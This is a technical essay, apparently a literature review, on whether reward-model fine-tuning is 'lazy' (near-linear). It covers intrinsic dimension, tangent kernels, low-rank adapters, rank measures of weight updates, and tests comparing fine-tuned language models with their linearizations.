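In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adjusting 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and worked best with at least a million. Larger models again needed fewer adjusted numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They build each training direction from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weight matrices, so the directions are not fully random.

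The 90% rule can be misleading for models that are already good at a task. In one of Morris and colleagues' tables, Qwen2.5-7B scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Its d90 is therefore zero, since it already exceeds the target of 82.5% before training. The share of the improvement recovered is more informative. On average over six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%.

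The same correction applies to reward models, because guessing ranks half of all pairs correctly. If full training reaches 75% accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual target of 90% of that accuracy is 67.5%. A model that reaches it has made only 70% of full training's gain over guessing.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, counted the trained parameters in low-rank adapters, so their figures are not comparable with counts of random directions. For a Gemma-3 model with 4 billion weights, the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed training accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 1.49 million to 5.2 billion, depending on how the example solutions were written. The count can exceed the size of the model because a full-rank adapter has more parameters than the matrix it changes. When half of the short worked solutions were wrong, the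 count rose from 3.92 million to 2.7 billion. Human preference labels also contain errors and disagreements, so a reward model might need many directions to fit its training labels even if the preferences behind them are simple.

Nobody appears to have published a d90 for a reward model built on a language model. The closest result is in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which trained small reward networks on simulated preferences between movements of robots and other simulated agents. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and after a short warm-up on all its weights, training adjusted only 200 numbers. With 60 comparisons, the networks predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four other methods. The main experiments took the directions from the warm-up run, but in a test on one task, random directions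 did at least as well once there were enough of them.

This is weak evidence that preferences have a low intrinsic dimension, because even a linear model with 200 adjustable numbers could usually fit any set of labels for 60 comparisons. The RoBERTa-Large result, with 207 numbers for 3,700 examples, is much more informative. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models the size of today's language models.

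### Why a few random directions can be enough

Random directions work if the loss is flat in most directions, because training then has to get only a few things right. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, turn this into a formula for a quadratic loss. Let cᵢ be the curvature of the loss along its i-th principal direction and Δᵢ the distance to the minimum along that direction. For each d, find the number q that solves

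d = Σ cᵢ / (cᵢ + q).

The best point within d random directions then has an expected excess loss of about

½ Σ [q·cᵢ / (cᵢ + q)] · Δᵢ².

If 128 directions are equally curved and all the others are flat, the formula predicts that training along d random directions leaves a fraction 1 − d/128 of the initial excess loss. Removing 90% of that loss therefore takes about 115 random directions. Cheng and colleagues measured about 114 for models with 1,024 and 16,384 weights. This helps to explain why extra weights barely changed the intrinsic dimension of Li and colleagues' networks.

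The required dimension also depends on the position of the minimum. In one test, Cheng and colleagues changed the minimum's direction from the starting point but kept its distance and the curvatures the same, and the required dimension changed by a factor of up to 37.

This formula uses the curvature of the loss, but laziness depends on the curvature of the score. A model whose score is exactly linear in its weights still has a curved loss under squared error, and its intrinsic dimension could be low or high. A flat loss does not guarantee a linear score either, because changes to the score may cancel out or barely affect the loss.

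Actual training can also differ from the quadratic approximation. For a small image-recognition network, Cheng and colleagues' quadratic test succeeded half the time at 431 dimensions, but training needed at least 3,072. For a small digit-recognition network, training needed fewer dimensions than the quadratic test, 939 instead of 1,478. The tests and the training defined success differently, so these gaps do not show how much the curvature changed during training.

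### Intrinsic dimension, effective dimension and rank

*From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) calls Li and colleagues' quantity the "effective dimension", which is also the name of a different quantity in regret bounds. There, the effective dimension is the log-determinant log det(I + G/λ), where G is the tangent kernel matrix of the options and λ is the ridge penalty. (Some papers divide it by a logarithm that depends on the number of rounds.)

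Suppose 1,000 options have initial gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and λ = 1. The log-determinant is then 1,000 · log 2, or about 693, whatever the correct scores are. The intrinsic dimension, however, depends on the correct scores. It is zero if the initial network already scores every option correctly, but if the correct scores are 1,000 arbitrary numbers, a linear model needs all 1,000 dimensions to fit them exactly. A developer who measured a d90 of 207 therefore could not use that number in Verma and colleagues' regret bound.

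The two quantities are mathematically related. If a model is linear and the loss is half the sum of squared errors over the options, the nonzero curvatures cᵢ equal the nonzero eigenvalues of G. But Cheng and colleagues' formula also contains the distances Δᵢ, which depend on the labels.

The rank of a weight update is the number of independent rows in the change to one weight matrix, and it differs from intrinsic dimension. A single trained number that multiplies a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gives an update of intrinsic dimension 1 and rank 4,096. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix has 8,192 trained numbers. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained changed each weight matrix by an update of rank at most 2. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces updates of nearly full rank, but those updates could still have a low intrinsic dimension.

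### A curved score along one direction

Suppose a reward model has one trained number, z, which starts at 0, and scores three responses, A, B and C. Annotators prefer A to both B and C.

| Response | Score | Score at z = 2 | Linearization at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z + z² | 6 | 2 |
| B | 1.5z | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss starts by raising z, because the preference for A over C pushes z up twice as hard as the preference for A over B pushes it down. Once z passes 0.5, the model ranks both pairs correctly. At z = 2, the model gives A a 95% chance of beating B, while the linearization gives A 27% and so ranks the pair wrongly. By then, the tangent kernel of A with itself has risen from 1 to 25.

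The linearization cannot fit these preferences with any other value of z, because it ranks A above C only if z is positive and A above B only if z is negative. The intrinsic dimension is still 1, and would be even if the model had another 999,999 weights that didn't affect the scores. Almost any random direction through those million weights would change z, so training one number would be enough.

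A high intrinsic dimension does not rule out laziness either. In Li and colleagues' problem with ten sums, every sum is linear in the parameters, so the linearization is exact. With 500 sums, the intrinsic dimension would be 500 and the linearization would still be exact.

### The curvature condition

A low intrinsic dimension means that a few directions are enough to reach the target. Training restricted to those directions is lazy only if the scores have little curvature along them over the distance the weights travel. For response A, whose score has an initial slope of 1 and a second derivative of 2, the linearization error is 2% of the predicted change at z = 0.02 and 200% at z = 2.

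Restricting training to a few directions makes this curvature much easier to measure. With 207 trained numbers, the second derivatives of one score form a 207 × 207 matrix with 21,528 distinct entries, compared with about 6 × 10^16 for all the weights of RoBERTa-Large. If the curvature were small, the reward model would be close to a linear model with 207 known features. Standard proofs for linear bandits could then apply without any condition on the network's width, if those features can represent the true reward.

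Zhou and Biyik's method needs a weaker form of linearity than lazy training, which requires one linearization to hold throughout training. The method uses an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the preference probability by a linear function around the current estimate and computes a new approximation after each comparison. The reward network therefore only has to be nearly linear over each update.

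Even a successful test in a random subspace would not show that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy, because the two follow different paths. On average, d random directions capture only a share d/D of a gradient's squared length. In a linear model, parameters restricted to those directions must therefore move about √(D/d) times the shortest possible distance to change a score by a given amount, or about 1,300 times for RoBERTa-Large with 207 directions. The restricted run could leave the region where the linearization is accurate even if ordinary fine-tuning stayed inside it. However, a score may also have much less curvature along random directions than along the path of ordinary training, so the linearization could instead be more accurate for the restricted run. Testing whether ordinary fine-tuning is lazy requires measuring the linearization error along its own path.

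## Low-rank adapters for reward models

Developers rarely train reward models along random directions, but they often use low-rank adapters, which also have few trainable parameters but learn their directions during training. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models with adapters were about as accurate as ones with all their weights trained. Lazy training would explain this, because a random low-rank restriction barely changes the tangent kernel. But an adapter can also succeed by learning new features.

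### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

An adapter leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so the adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one in 256. A usually starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the product is zero and the model starts out unchanged.

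The product makes W nonlinear in the trained numbers. If A₀ is the starting value of A, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes during training, then (leaving out the scale factor)

BA = ΔB·A₀ + ΔB·ΔA.

Only the first term is linear in the trained parameters. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) similarly splits an adapter's effect on a layer into linear terms, which change one matrix at a time, and a multiplicative term. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) drops the multiplicative term to simplify its analysis.

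The smallest adapter has one number in each matrix and gives the score b·a. It is the two-weight network, except that b starts at zero. The table shows what happens when gradient descent with small steps raises the score to 3.

| Starting value of a | Final b and a | Score of the linearization | Error as share of the score | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.594 and 1.882 | 1.594 | 47% | 1 → 6.1 |
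| 10 | 0.300 and 10.004 | 2.999 | 0.04% | 100 → 100.2 |

An adapter is therefore lazy in its own parameters only if A stays close to its random start. Plain gradient descent helps at first, because the gradient for A is proportional to B, which is still tiny. The Adam optimizer removes this protection by rescaling small gradients, so it moves each entry of A by about the learning rate per step. In the usual setup, the entries of A start between −1/64 and 1/64 for a matrix of width 4,096. At a learning rate of 0.0002, 78 steps in the same direction would move an entry by 1/64. (Real steps partly cancel, so it takes longer.)

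Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports experiments comparing adapters with full fine-tuning. In long supervised runs, the B matrices ended up with larger spectral norms than the A matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Since B started at zero, A's gradients probably grew large enough to change the adapter's tangent kernel substantially.

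The reward model itself could still be lazy, because its score could be nearly linear in W even though W is nonlinear in A and B.

### Reward models trained with adapters

Sidahmed and colleagues attached adapters to the attention matrices of Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro models and trained less than 0.1% of the large models' weights. They used six datasets and reported reward-model accuracies for four of them. The device-control task involves judging actions in a phone's interface.

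| Model and training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Device control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S, all weights | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| PaLM 2 S, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| PaLM 2 S, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| PaLM 2 S, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| PaLM 2 S, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| PaLM 2 XXS, all weights | 73.4% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
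| PaLM 2 XXS, rank 8 | 72.5% | 79.3% | not given | 87.1% |
| PaLM 2 XXS, rank 4 | not given | 77.8% | 73.2% | 85.8% |

PaLM 2 S averaged 82.9% accuracy across the four tasks with all weights trained, compared with 81.2% at rank 1, 83.0% at rank 4 and 81.4% at rank 16. Rank had no consistent effect, and the differences look like noise. On the fifth dataset, visual question answering, adapters of rank 1 to 32 scored 0.6 to 1.2 points below full training. The sixth dataset, which contains summaries of chat messages, has no reported reward-model accuracy.

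Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters come closer to full training as the model grows. This holds for harmlessness and summaries, but on helpfulness the best adapter trailed full training by about one point at both the smallest and the largest size. On device control, it led by 2.7 points at the smallest size and trailed by 0.9 at the largest. Adapters more clearly reduced the memory and time needed to train reward models, using 43% to 74% of full training's peak memory and running 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast.

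The small amount of information in preference labels helps explain why rank 1 is nearly enough. Each label carries at most one bit, so the labels for the 155,577 comparisons that Driss and colleagues used contain at most 155,577 bits. According to Thinking Machines, a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has three million parameters, and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. The adapter could therefore hold nearly 40 times as many bits as the labels contain. This shows only that the adapter has enough capacity, since training could still fail to find a good solution.

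Later comparisons on reward models are scarce. *R3* (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 or 14,000 examples and tested them on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Its models based on Qwen3 4B averaged 79.6% to 79.9% with adapters and 80.0% to 80.6% with full training. The 8B models averaged 81.4% with adapters and 81.4% to 81.8% with full training. The gap was larger for a distilled 14B model, where an adapter version averaged 79.2% and a fully trained one 82.1%. These models score responses against written rubrics, so the results may not carry over exactly to a model with a single scoring layer.

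### Ensembles and the starting point

Adapters also reduce the resources needed to train several reward models at once. The members of an ensemble share one language model, and each has its own adapter and scoring layer. The spread of their scores estimates uncertainty, much like the error bars in a bandit algorithm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built such an ensemble of three on a seven-billion-weight Llama model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 200 responses, it did about as well as three separately trained reward models and better than an ensemble that differed only in the scoring layers.

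But adapters alone had performed poorly in their experiments, which they attribute to the original model not having learned to predict rewards at all. They first had to fine-tune the whole language model on a separate set of noisier preferences, then train the adapters on human ones. Perhaps the first stage learns features that suit preferences and the second only adjusts them slightly. The second stage could then be lazy even if the first is not, but they didn't measure this.

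*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, also finds that the starting model matters. Model size and initialization affected the results most, and the paper recommends starting from models already tuned for reward modelling. One of the methods it compares trains an ensemble of small networks on a language model's embeddings and penalizes distance from the initial weights, as the weight radius requires.

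### Where adapters fall behind

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or 20 billion tokens of text. Adapters of the usual ranks learned less than fully fine-tuned models.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each. High-rank adapters had almost the same learning curves as full fine-tuning, while low-rank adapters kept up until they ran out of capacity and then learned more slowly. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where each episode supplies roughly one bit of information, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Training a reward model is closer to this case than to training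 on billions of tokens.

Poor tuning can make adapters look worse than they are. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a model with a classification layer learned to recognize unsafe prompts. Over 15 runs each, full training averaged 84.6% and adapters 82.6%. Adapters scored 3.4 points lower at the chosen learning rate than at their best one, while full training scored only 0.2 points lower. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2-point gap between the two methods.

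The scale factor can cause a similar problem. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trained a text-embedding model on 750 preference examples with the Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. The paper suggests that extra capacity overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. However, it set α to three times the rank, so α/r stayed fixed while the number of terms in BA grew. With the same learning rate, the first steps at rank 64 changed the weights about 16 times as much as at rank 4, so the drop may be due to step size. The experiment also used only one random seed.

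One result for policies does suggest that low-rank adapters lack capacity. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains language models on scores from AI judges. Full training scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three different reward signals, while rank-32 adapters scored 0.295 with all three.

Performance also depends on which layers have adapters. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trained parameters. Sidahmed and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, so their adapters may have been at a disadvantage that did not show up on preference data.

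### Rank and the noise baseline

Fine-tuning can have a low intrinsic dimension, but this doesn't imply that its weight updates are low-rank. Some developers assume that adapters work because full updates are nearly low-rank. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trains its reward model with a rank-256 adapter and gives low intrinsic dimension as one reason to expect the adapter to be representative of full fine-tuning.

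The measured rank of an update depends heavily on the measure. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and its singular values are the strengths of those pieces. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares two measures of rank based on these values. One counts the singular values that exceed 1% of the largest. The other, stable rank, divides the sum of all squared singular values by the largest square, so it is small when a few pieces dominate. The table gives both as a share of the maximum rank for updates to a Qwen model with half a billion weights.

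| Update | Count above 1% | Stable rank | Share of squared length in the strongest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Instruction tuning | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| DPO, real labels | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half of the labels swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Text with scrambled word order | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

The instruction-tuning update looks almost like noise by rank count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measures are right because the update has a few strong components and many weak ones. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that preference training produces nearly full-rank updates is also based on a count, so it is compatible with Altaf's results.

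The DPO runs used 10,000 preference pairs. For the control, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, leaving no net preference to learn. The model trained on real labels ranked the right response higher in 65% of held-out pairs, and the control did so in 51%. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. Their 16 strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.28 for two DPO runs with different random seeds. Preference learning was fairly weak in these runs and the control kept half of the real labels, so stronger training might produce a clearer difference between the updates.

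In a linear model, the update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training pairs, and swapping a label mainly reverses the sign of one term, so it would not be surprising if the two updates looked alike. The result is compatible with lazy training but is hardly evidence for it, since a nonlinear network is also trained on the same texts in both runs and could produce similar updates too.

By these figures, a rank-8 adapter cannot copy a typical full DPO update. The update's strongest rank-one piece holds 5.8% of its squared length on average, so the eight strongest hold at most about 46%. Capturing 90% of the squared length takes more than half of the maximum rank. If a rank-8 adapter is as accurate as full fine-tuning, either it found a different update or the part of the full update it missed had little effect on accuracy.

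*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2025) did find a structural difference between the two methods. According to Altaf's summary, adapters introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Whether this happens in a reward model depends on how far the weights move. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02 has a norm of 82 and a largest singular value of about 2.6. An update of 0.1% of the norm, typical for DPO, has a largest singular value of at most 0.08, which is too small to introduce a dominant direction even if the update has rank 1.

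The rank of a weight update isn't enough to determine whether training was lazy, because a full-rank update can have an exactly linear effect on the score and a rank-1 update can have a strongly nonlinear one.

### Why adapters would work in the lazy regime

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that if the tangent kernel at the initial weights describes full fine-tuning, an adapter of sufficient rank has nearly the same kernel and so learns nearly the same function. For the proof, let G be the gradient of the score with respect to a weight matrix for one input, and G′ the gradient for another.

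1. B starts at zero, so the gradient with respect to A is zero and A does not contribute to the kernel.
2. The gradient with respect to B is GA₀ᵀ, a random projection of G.
3. The adapter's kernel is therefore the inner product of GA₀ᵀ and G′A₀ᵀ. With suitable scaling, its average over random A₀ is the inner product of G and G′, which is the kernel of full training.

The rank determines how far a single random draw is from this average. If G has rank 1, the relative error in the kernel of an input with itself is typically √(2/r), or 50% at rank 8. A model has many adapted matrices, each with an independent random draw, so the errors partly cancel. With 200 matrices that contribute equally, the error falls to about 3.5% at rank 8 and 10% at rank 1. Lazy training could explain why rank made so little difference in Sidahmed and colleagues' experiments.

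This explanation is incomplete because an adapter preserves the full kernel only if it covers the layers that contribute most to that kernel. Thinking Machines point out that these are usually the layers with the most parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone would follow a different kernel, even if training were perfectly lazy.

Malladi and colleagues also stress that their theorem explains the success of adapters only if full fine-tuning already follows its kernel. They prove that it does for very wide pretrained models when the task resembles pretraining closely enough that the loss has almost no slope at the start. They note that a task with a new, randomly initialized output layer cannot satisfy this condition. Most reward models have such a layer. If it starts at zero, every pair has equal scores, and the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is one half in size however good the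 pretrained model is. (Malladi and colleagues' experiments on tasks phrased as prompts are a direct test of linearity, which the next section covers.)

A second theory lets A learn. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the outputs are linear in W but keep the product BA. The loss is then not convex in A and B, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a bad local minimum. They prove that this generically doesn't happen if

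r(r + 1)/2 > KN,

where N is the number of training examples and K the number of outputs, which is 1 for a reward model.

The left side is the number of ways to mix the strengths of an update's r directions. Each training example fixes one combination of them. If there are more ways than examples, the update can change without affecting any training score until one of its directions disappears, which leaves a solution of lower rank. With a tiny random term added to the loss, the same count also rules out bad local minima.

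The condition requires rank 141 for 10,000 comparisons and rank 558 for Driss and colleagues' 155,577. Rank 8 covers only 35 comparisons and rank 1 covers none, yet Sidahmed and colleagues' rank-1 reward models trained well, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Jang and colleagues tested their theory on models they had linearized beforehand, so their experiments show that adapters can train well in the lazy regime but not that real fine-tuning stays in it.

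The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which the Bradley-Terry loss may lack without a penalty. Weight decay solves this, and on adapters it has a useful side effect. Ordinary weight decay on A and B pulls their product towards zero, so it pulls W back towards its pretrained value. Suppose that all scores start equal and training minimizes the average loss plus ½λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). At the minimum, this total cannot exceed log 2, its value when A and B are both zero. Since ‖BA‖ is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), it follows that

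‖BA‖ ≤ log 2 / λ.

Ordinary weight decay thus gives an adapter reward model a weight radius, but does not give one to a fully trained model. The radius is loose, since at λ = 0.01 and α/r = 1 it is 69, nearly the norm of the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix above. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that favouring weights close to the pretrained ones also brings the fine-tuned model closer to its linearization.

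### Why adapters would work outside it

Adapters can also succeed when no linearization holds. In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) distinguish a special regime, which includes the idealized cases where linearization works, from a more realistic generic one. They prove that adapter training in the generic regime ends either at a global minimum with low rank and small weights or at a solution with high rank and large weights. They argue that starting B at zero and using weight decay favour the first outcome, which would explain why adapters usually train well.

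Two other analyses use simplified models. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) analyzes gradient descent on an adapter that starts with very small weights and learns a rank-1 correction to a product of matrices. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024) studies one network learning to imitate another in a setting where training is inherently nonlinear. Reward models usually learn from thousands of examples, but this second paper argues that the kernel approximation is mainly relevant for fine-tuning on a few dozen.

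In this regime, A can turn towards useful directions. If the best change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has rank 1, a rank-1 adapter can represent it exactly once A points in the right direction. If A stays random, even a rank-8 adapter can typically reproduce only about 0.2% (8/4,096) of that change's squared length. The adapter may still fit the training scores, but with a different update.

In Thinking Machines' experiment on 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches harmed adapter training more than they harmed full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. This is also hard to explain with a shared kernel, because batch size should affect both methods similarly if they follow nearly the same fixed kernel. Thinking Machines attribute the difference to the product BA. The experiment used supervised training on long texts, so a reward model trained with one label per pair could behave differently.

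### Telling the two regimes apart

High accuracy at low rank fits both accounts. What would separate them is a comparison of three numbers for each held-out pair, all taken from one trained adapter:

- the actual change in the score difference during training;
- the change that the initial gradient with respect to W predicts for the full product BA;
- the change that the same gradient predicts for ΔB·A₀ alone, as if A had never moved.

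If all three agree, the adapter behaved as Malladi and colleagues' theorem describes. If the first two agree but the third does not, the score was linear in the weights but training changed the matrix A, as in Jang and colleagues' theory. A large difference between the first two means that the model left the lazy regime, however accurate it is. Each prediction takes about as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations of the model.

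If the new scoring layer starts at zero, the score's gradient with respect to every adapter weight is also zero, and so are both predictions. The experimenter should therefore fit the scoring layer on the frozen language model first, then train the adapter from there. The linearization must also include any further changes to the scoring layer.

A simpler check uses only the adapter's weights at the start and end of training. It measures the share of BA's squared length that lies in the span of A₀'s rows. At rank 8 and width 4,096, this share is 100% if A has not moved and about 0.2% if its rows have turned to unrelated directions. A low share would rule out the account in which A stays near its random initialization, but only the comparison of predicted and actual scores can show whether the reward model was close to linear.

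## Direct tests of linearity in fine-tuned language models

Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their linearizations and found that fine-tuning a small language model was close to linear when the task was judging film reviews, but not when it was judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks used the same network, so width cannot explain the difference. A criterion from Chizat and colleagues could explain it, because the criterion depends on how far training has to move the outputs.

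### A criterion without width

Suppose training has to move a score by a distance D. Let g be the length of the score's gradient at the initial weights, and let H be the curvature, the fastest rate at which that gradient can change as the weights move. Then:

1. At a slope of g, moving the score by D takes a weight change of about D/g.
2. Over that distance, the gradient changes by at most about H·D/g.
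3. As a share of the initial gradient, this change is κ = D·H/g².

Training is lazy if κ is far below 1, and the linearization error is then at most about κ/2 of the score. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derive the same expression from their one-step test.

In the two-weight network, H is 1 and g² is a² + w². For a score of 3, κ is 1.5 if the weights start at (1, 1), where the actual error was 33%, and 0.015 if they start at (10, 10), where it was 0.7%. A large κ does not rule out lazy training, and even a small one can overstate the error. The one-number adapter that started at b = 0 and a = 10 has a κ of 0.03, which allows an error of 1.5%. The actual error was 0.04%, because the weights moved almost entirely along b and the score is exactly linear in b.

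Width affects κ only through g and H. For a two-layer network with m smooth hidden units, whose summed output is multiplied by s, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·s). If the constants are 1, this bound is about 0.03 at width 4,096 with s = 1/√m, the scaling used in most tangent-kernel theory. With s = 1/m, the bound stays near 1 however wide the network is.

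Multiplying the output by a constant can make any smooth model lazy if its initial output is zero. Multiplying by α scales both g and H by α, so κ = D·H/g² falls by a factor of α. For the network at (1, 1), multiplying the score by 100 reduces κ from 1.5 to 0.015, the same as for the network at (10, 10).

DPO's constant β is a multiplier of this kind. For the preferred response to lead by 3 at β = 0.1, its probability relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of e^30. At β = 5, a factor of e^0.6, or 1.8, is enough, and κ is 50 times smaller. But Shiromani found that raising β from 0.1 to 5 barely changed how far the Adam optimizer moved the weights. To make training lazier, a developer would also have to lower the learning rate or stop earlier.

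Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the scaled network's outputs stay within order 1/α of those of a linear model trained alongside it. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss, but its constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, they give a more explicit bound on the gap of K²·κ times the initial error, where K is the number of gradient steps of size 1/g². With κ = 0.015, this bound is smaller than the initial error only for the first eight steps. Their bounds for unlimited training assume a strongly convex loss, so they don't cover the Bradley-Terry loss, which flattens out as the lead grows.

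That loss also has no target score, so for a reward model, D has to be the lead reached so far in training. The criterion therefore gets harder to meet as training goes on.

### Three measurements

Besides measuring the linearization error and the drift of the tangent kernel, researchers can train a separate linear model on the initial gradients and compare its accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning. Equal accuracy is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for linearity, because two quite different functions can be equally accurate.

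All of these tests have to cover the whole run. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) compares two approximations of a network of width 200 trained to tell handwritten threes from fives. One uses a single linearization at the initial weights, and the other computes a new linearization at every step and adds up the predicted changes. At small learning rates, the step-by-step version was almost exact, while the single linearization had errors orders of magnitude larger. Passing a step-by-step test is therefore weak evidence of laziness.

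### Fourteen tasks on one language model

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, on 14 text-classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data. In most experiments, they phrased the task as filling in a blank. For example, they followed a film review with "It was" and a blank, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible".

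The usual tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, so they derived a different one for Adam. Early in training, Adam with a small learning rate moves every weight by about the same amount, and only the sign of the gradient matters. A step on input x′ then changes the output for input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)),

where f is the model's output. This kernel is not symmetric. If the two gradients are (3, 1) and (1, −2), then K(x, x′) is 2 and K(x′, x) is −1. Malladi and colleagues also tested a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients, and on most tasks the two performed about equally well.

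Models that used the initial kernel came close to fine-tuning on many tasks. With 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent, the kernel reached 89.2% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and fine-tuning reached 89.7%. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, the kernel reached 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if the kernel reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, and they conclude that it consistently solves 12 of the 14 tasks.

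They also evaluated the linearization at the weights Adam found. The last column of the table gives the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the linearization reproduced, calculated from their averages for 64 examples per label.

| Task | Before training | Linearization | Fine-tuned model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews (CR) | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 104% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
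| Film reviews (MR) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

The linearization gained between 7 and 13 points on each of these tasks. It fell short of fine-tuning where fine-tuning gained 20 points or more, as expected if a larger D makes training less lazy. Malladi and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the prompts instead. In MNLI and SNLI, for example, joining the two sentences with the word "Maybe" gives ungrammatical text, so the task hardly resembles pretraining.

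They found that 8 of the 14 tasks consistently show what they call kernel behaviour. But they set their thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are lenient. The linearization had to reproduce only half of the improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so a typical entry could almost triple. In the two-weight network that went from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the linearization reproduced two thirds of the score, which would have met the first threshold.

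Reward models resemble a different version of the experiment, in which Malladi and colleagues left out the prompt and put a new classification layer on top of the model. They fitted this layer on the frozen model first, so that training would start close to a good solution. Even so, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by an average of 9.8 points on the six tasks they highlight, compared with 1.9 points when they used a prompt. The largest gap, 16.4 points, was on a task where the kernel's results varied a lot between samples. Excluding that task, the average gap is 8.5 points without a prompt and 1.7 with one.

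The largest experiments by Malladi and colleagues used 512 examples per label, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a typical reward model. Their kernel for Adam also applies only to early training. They cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

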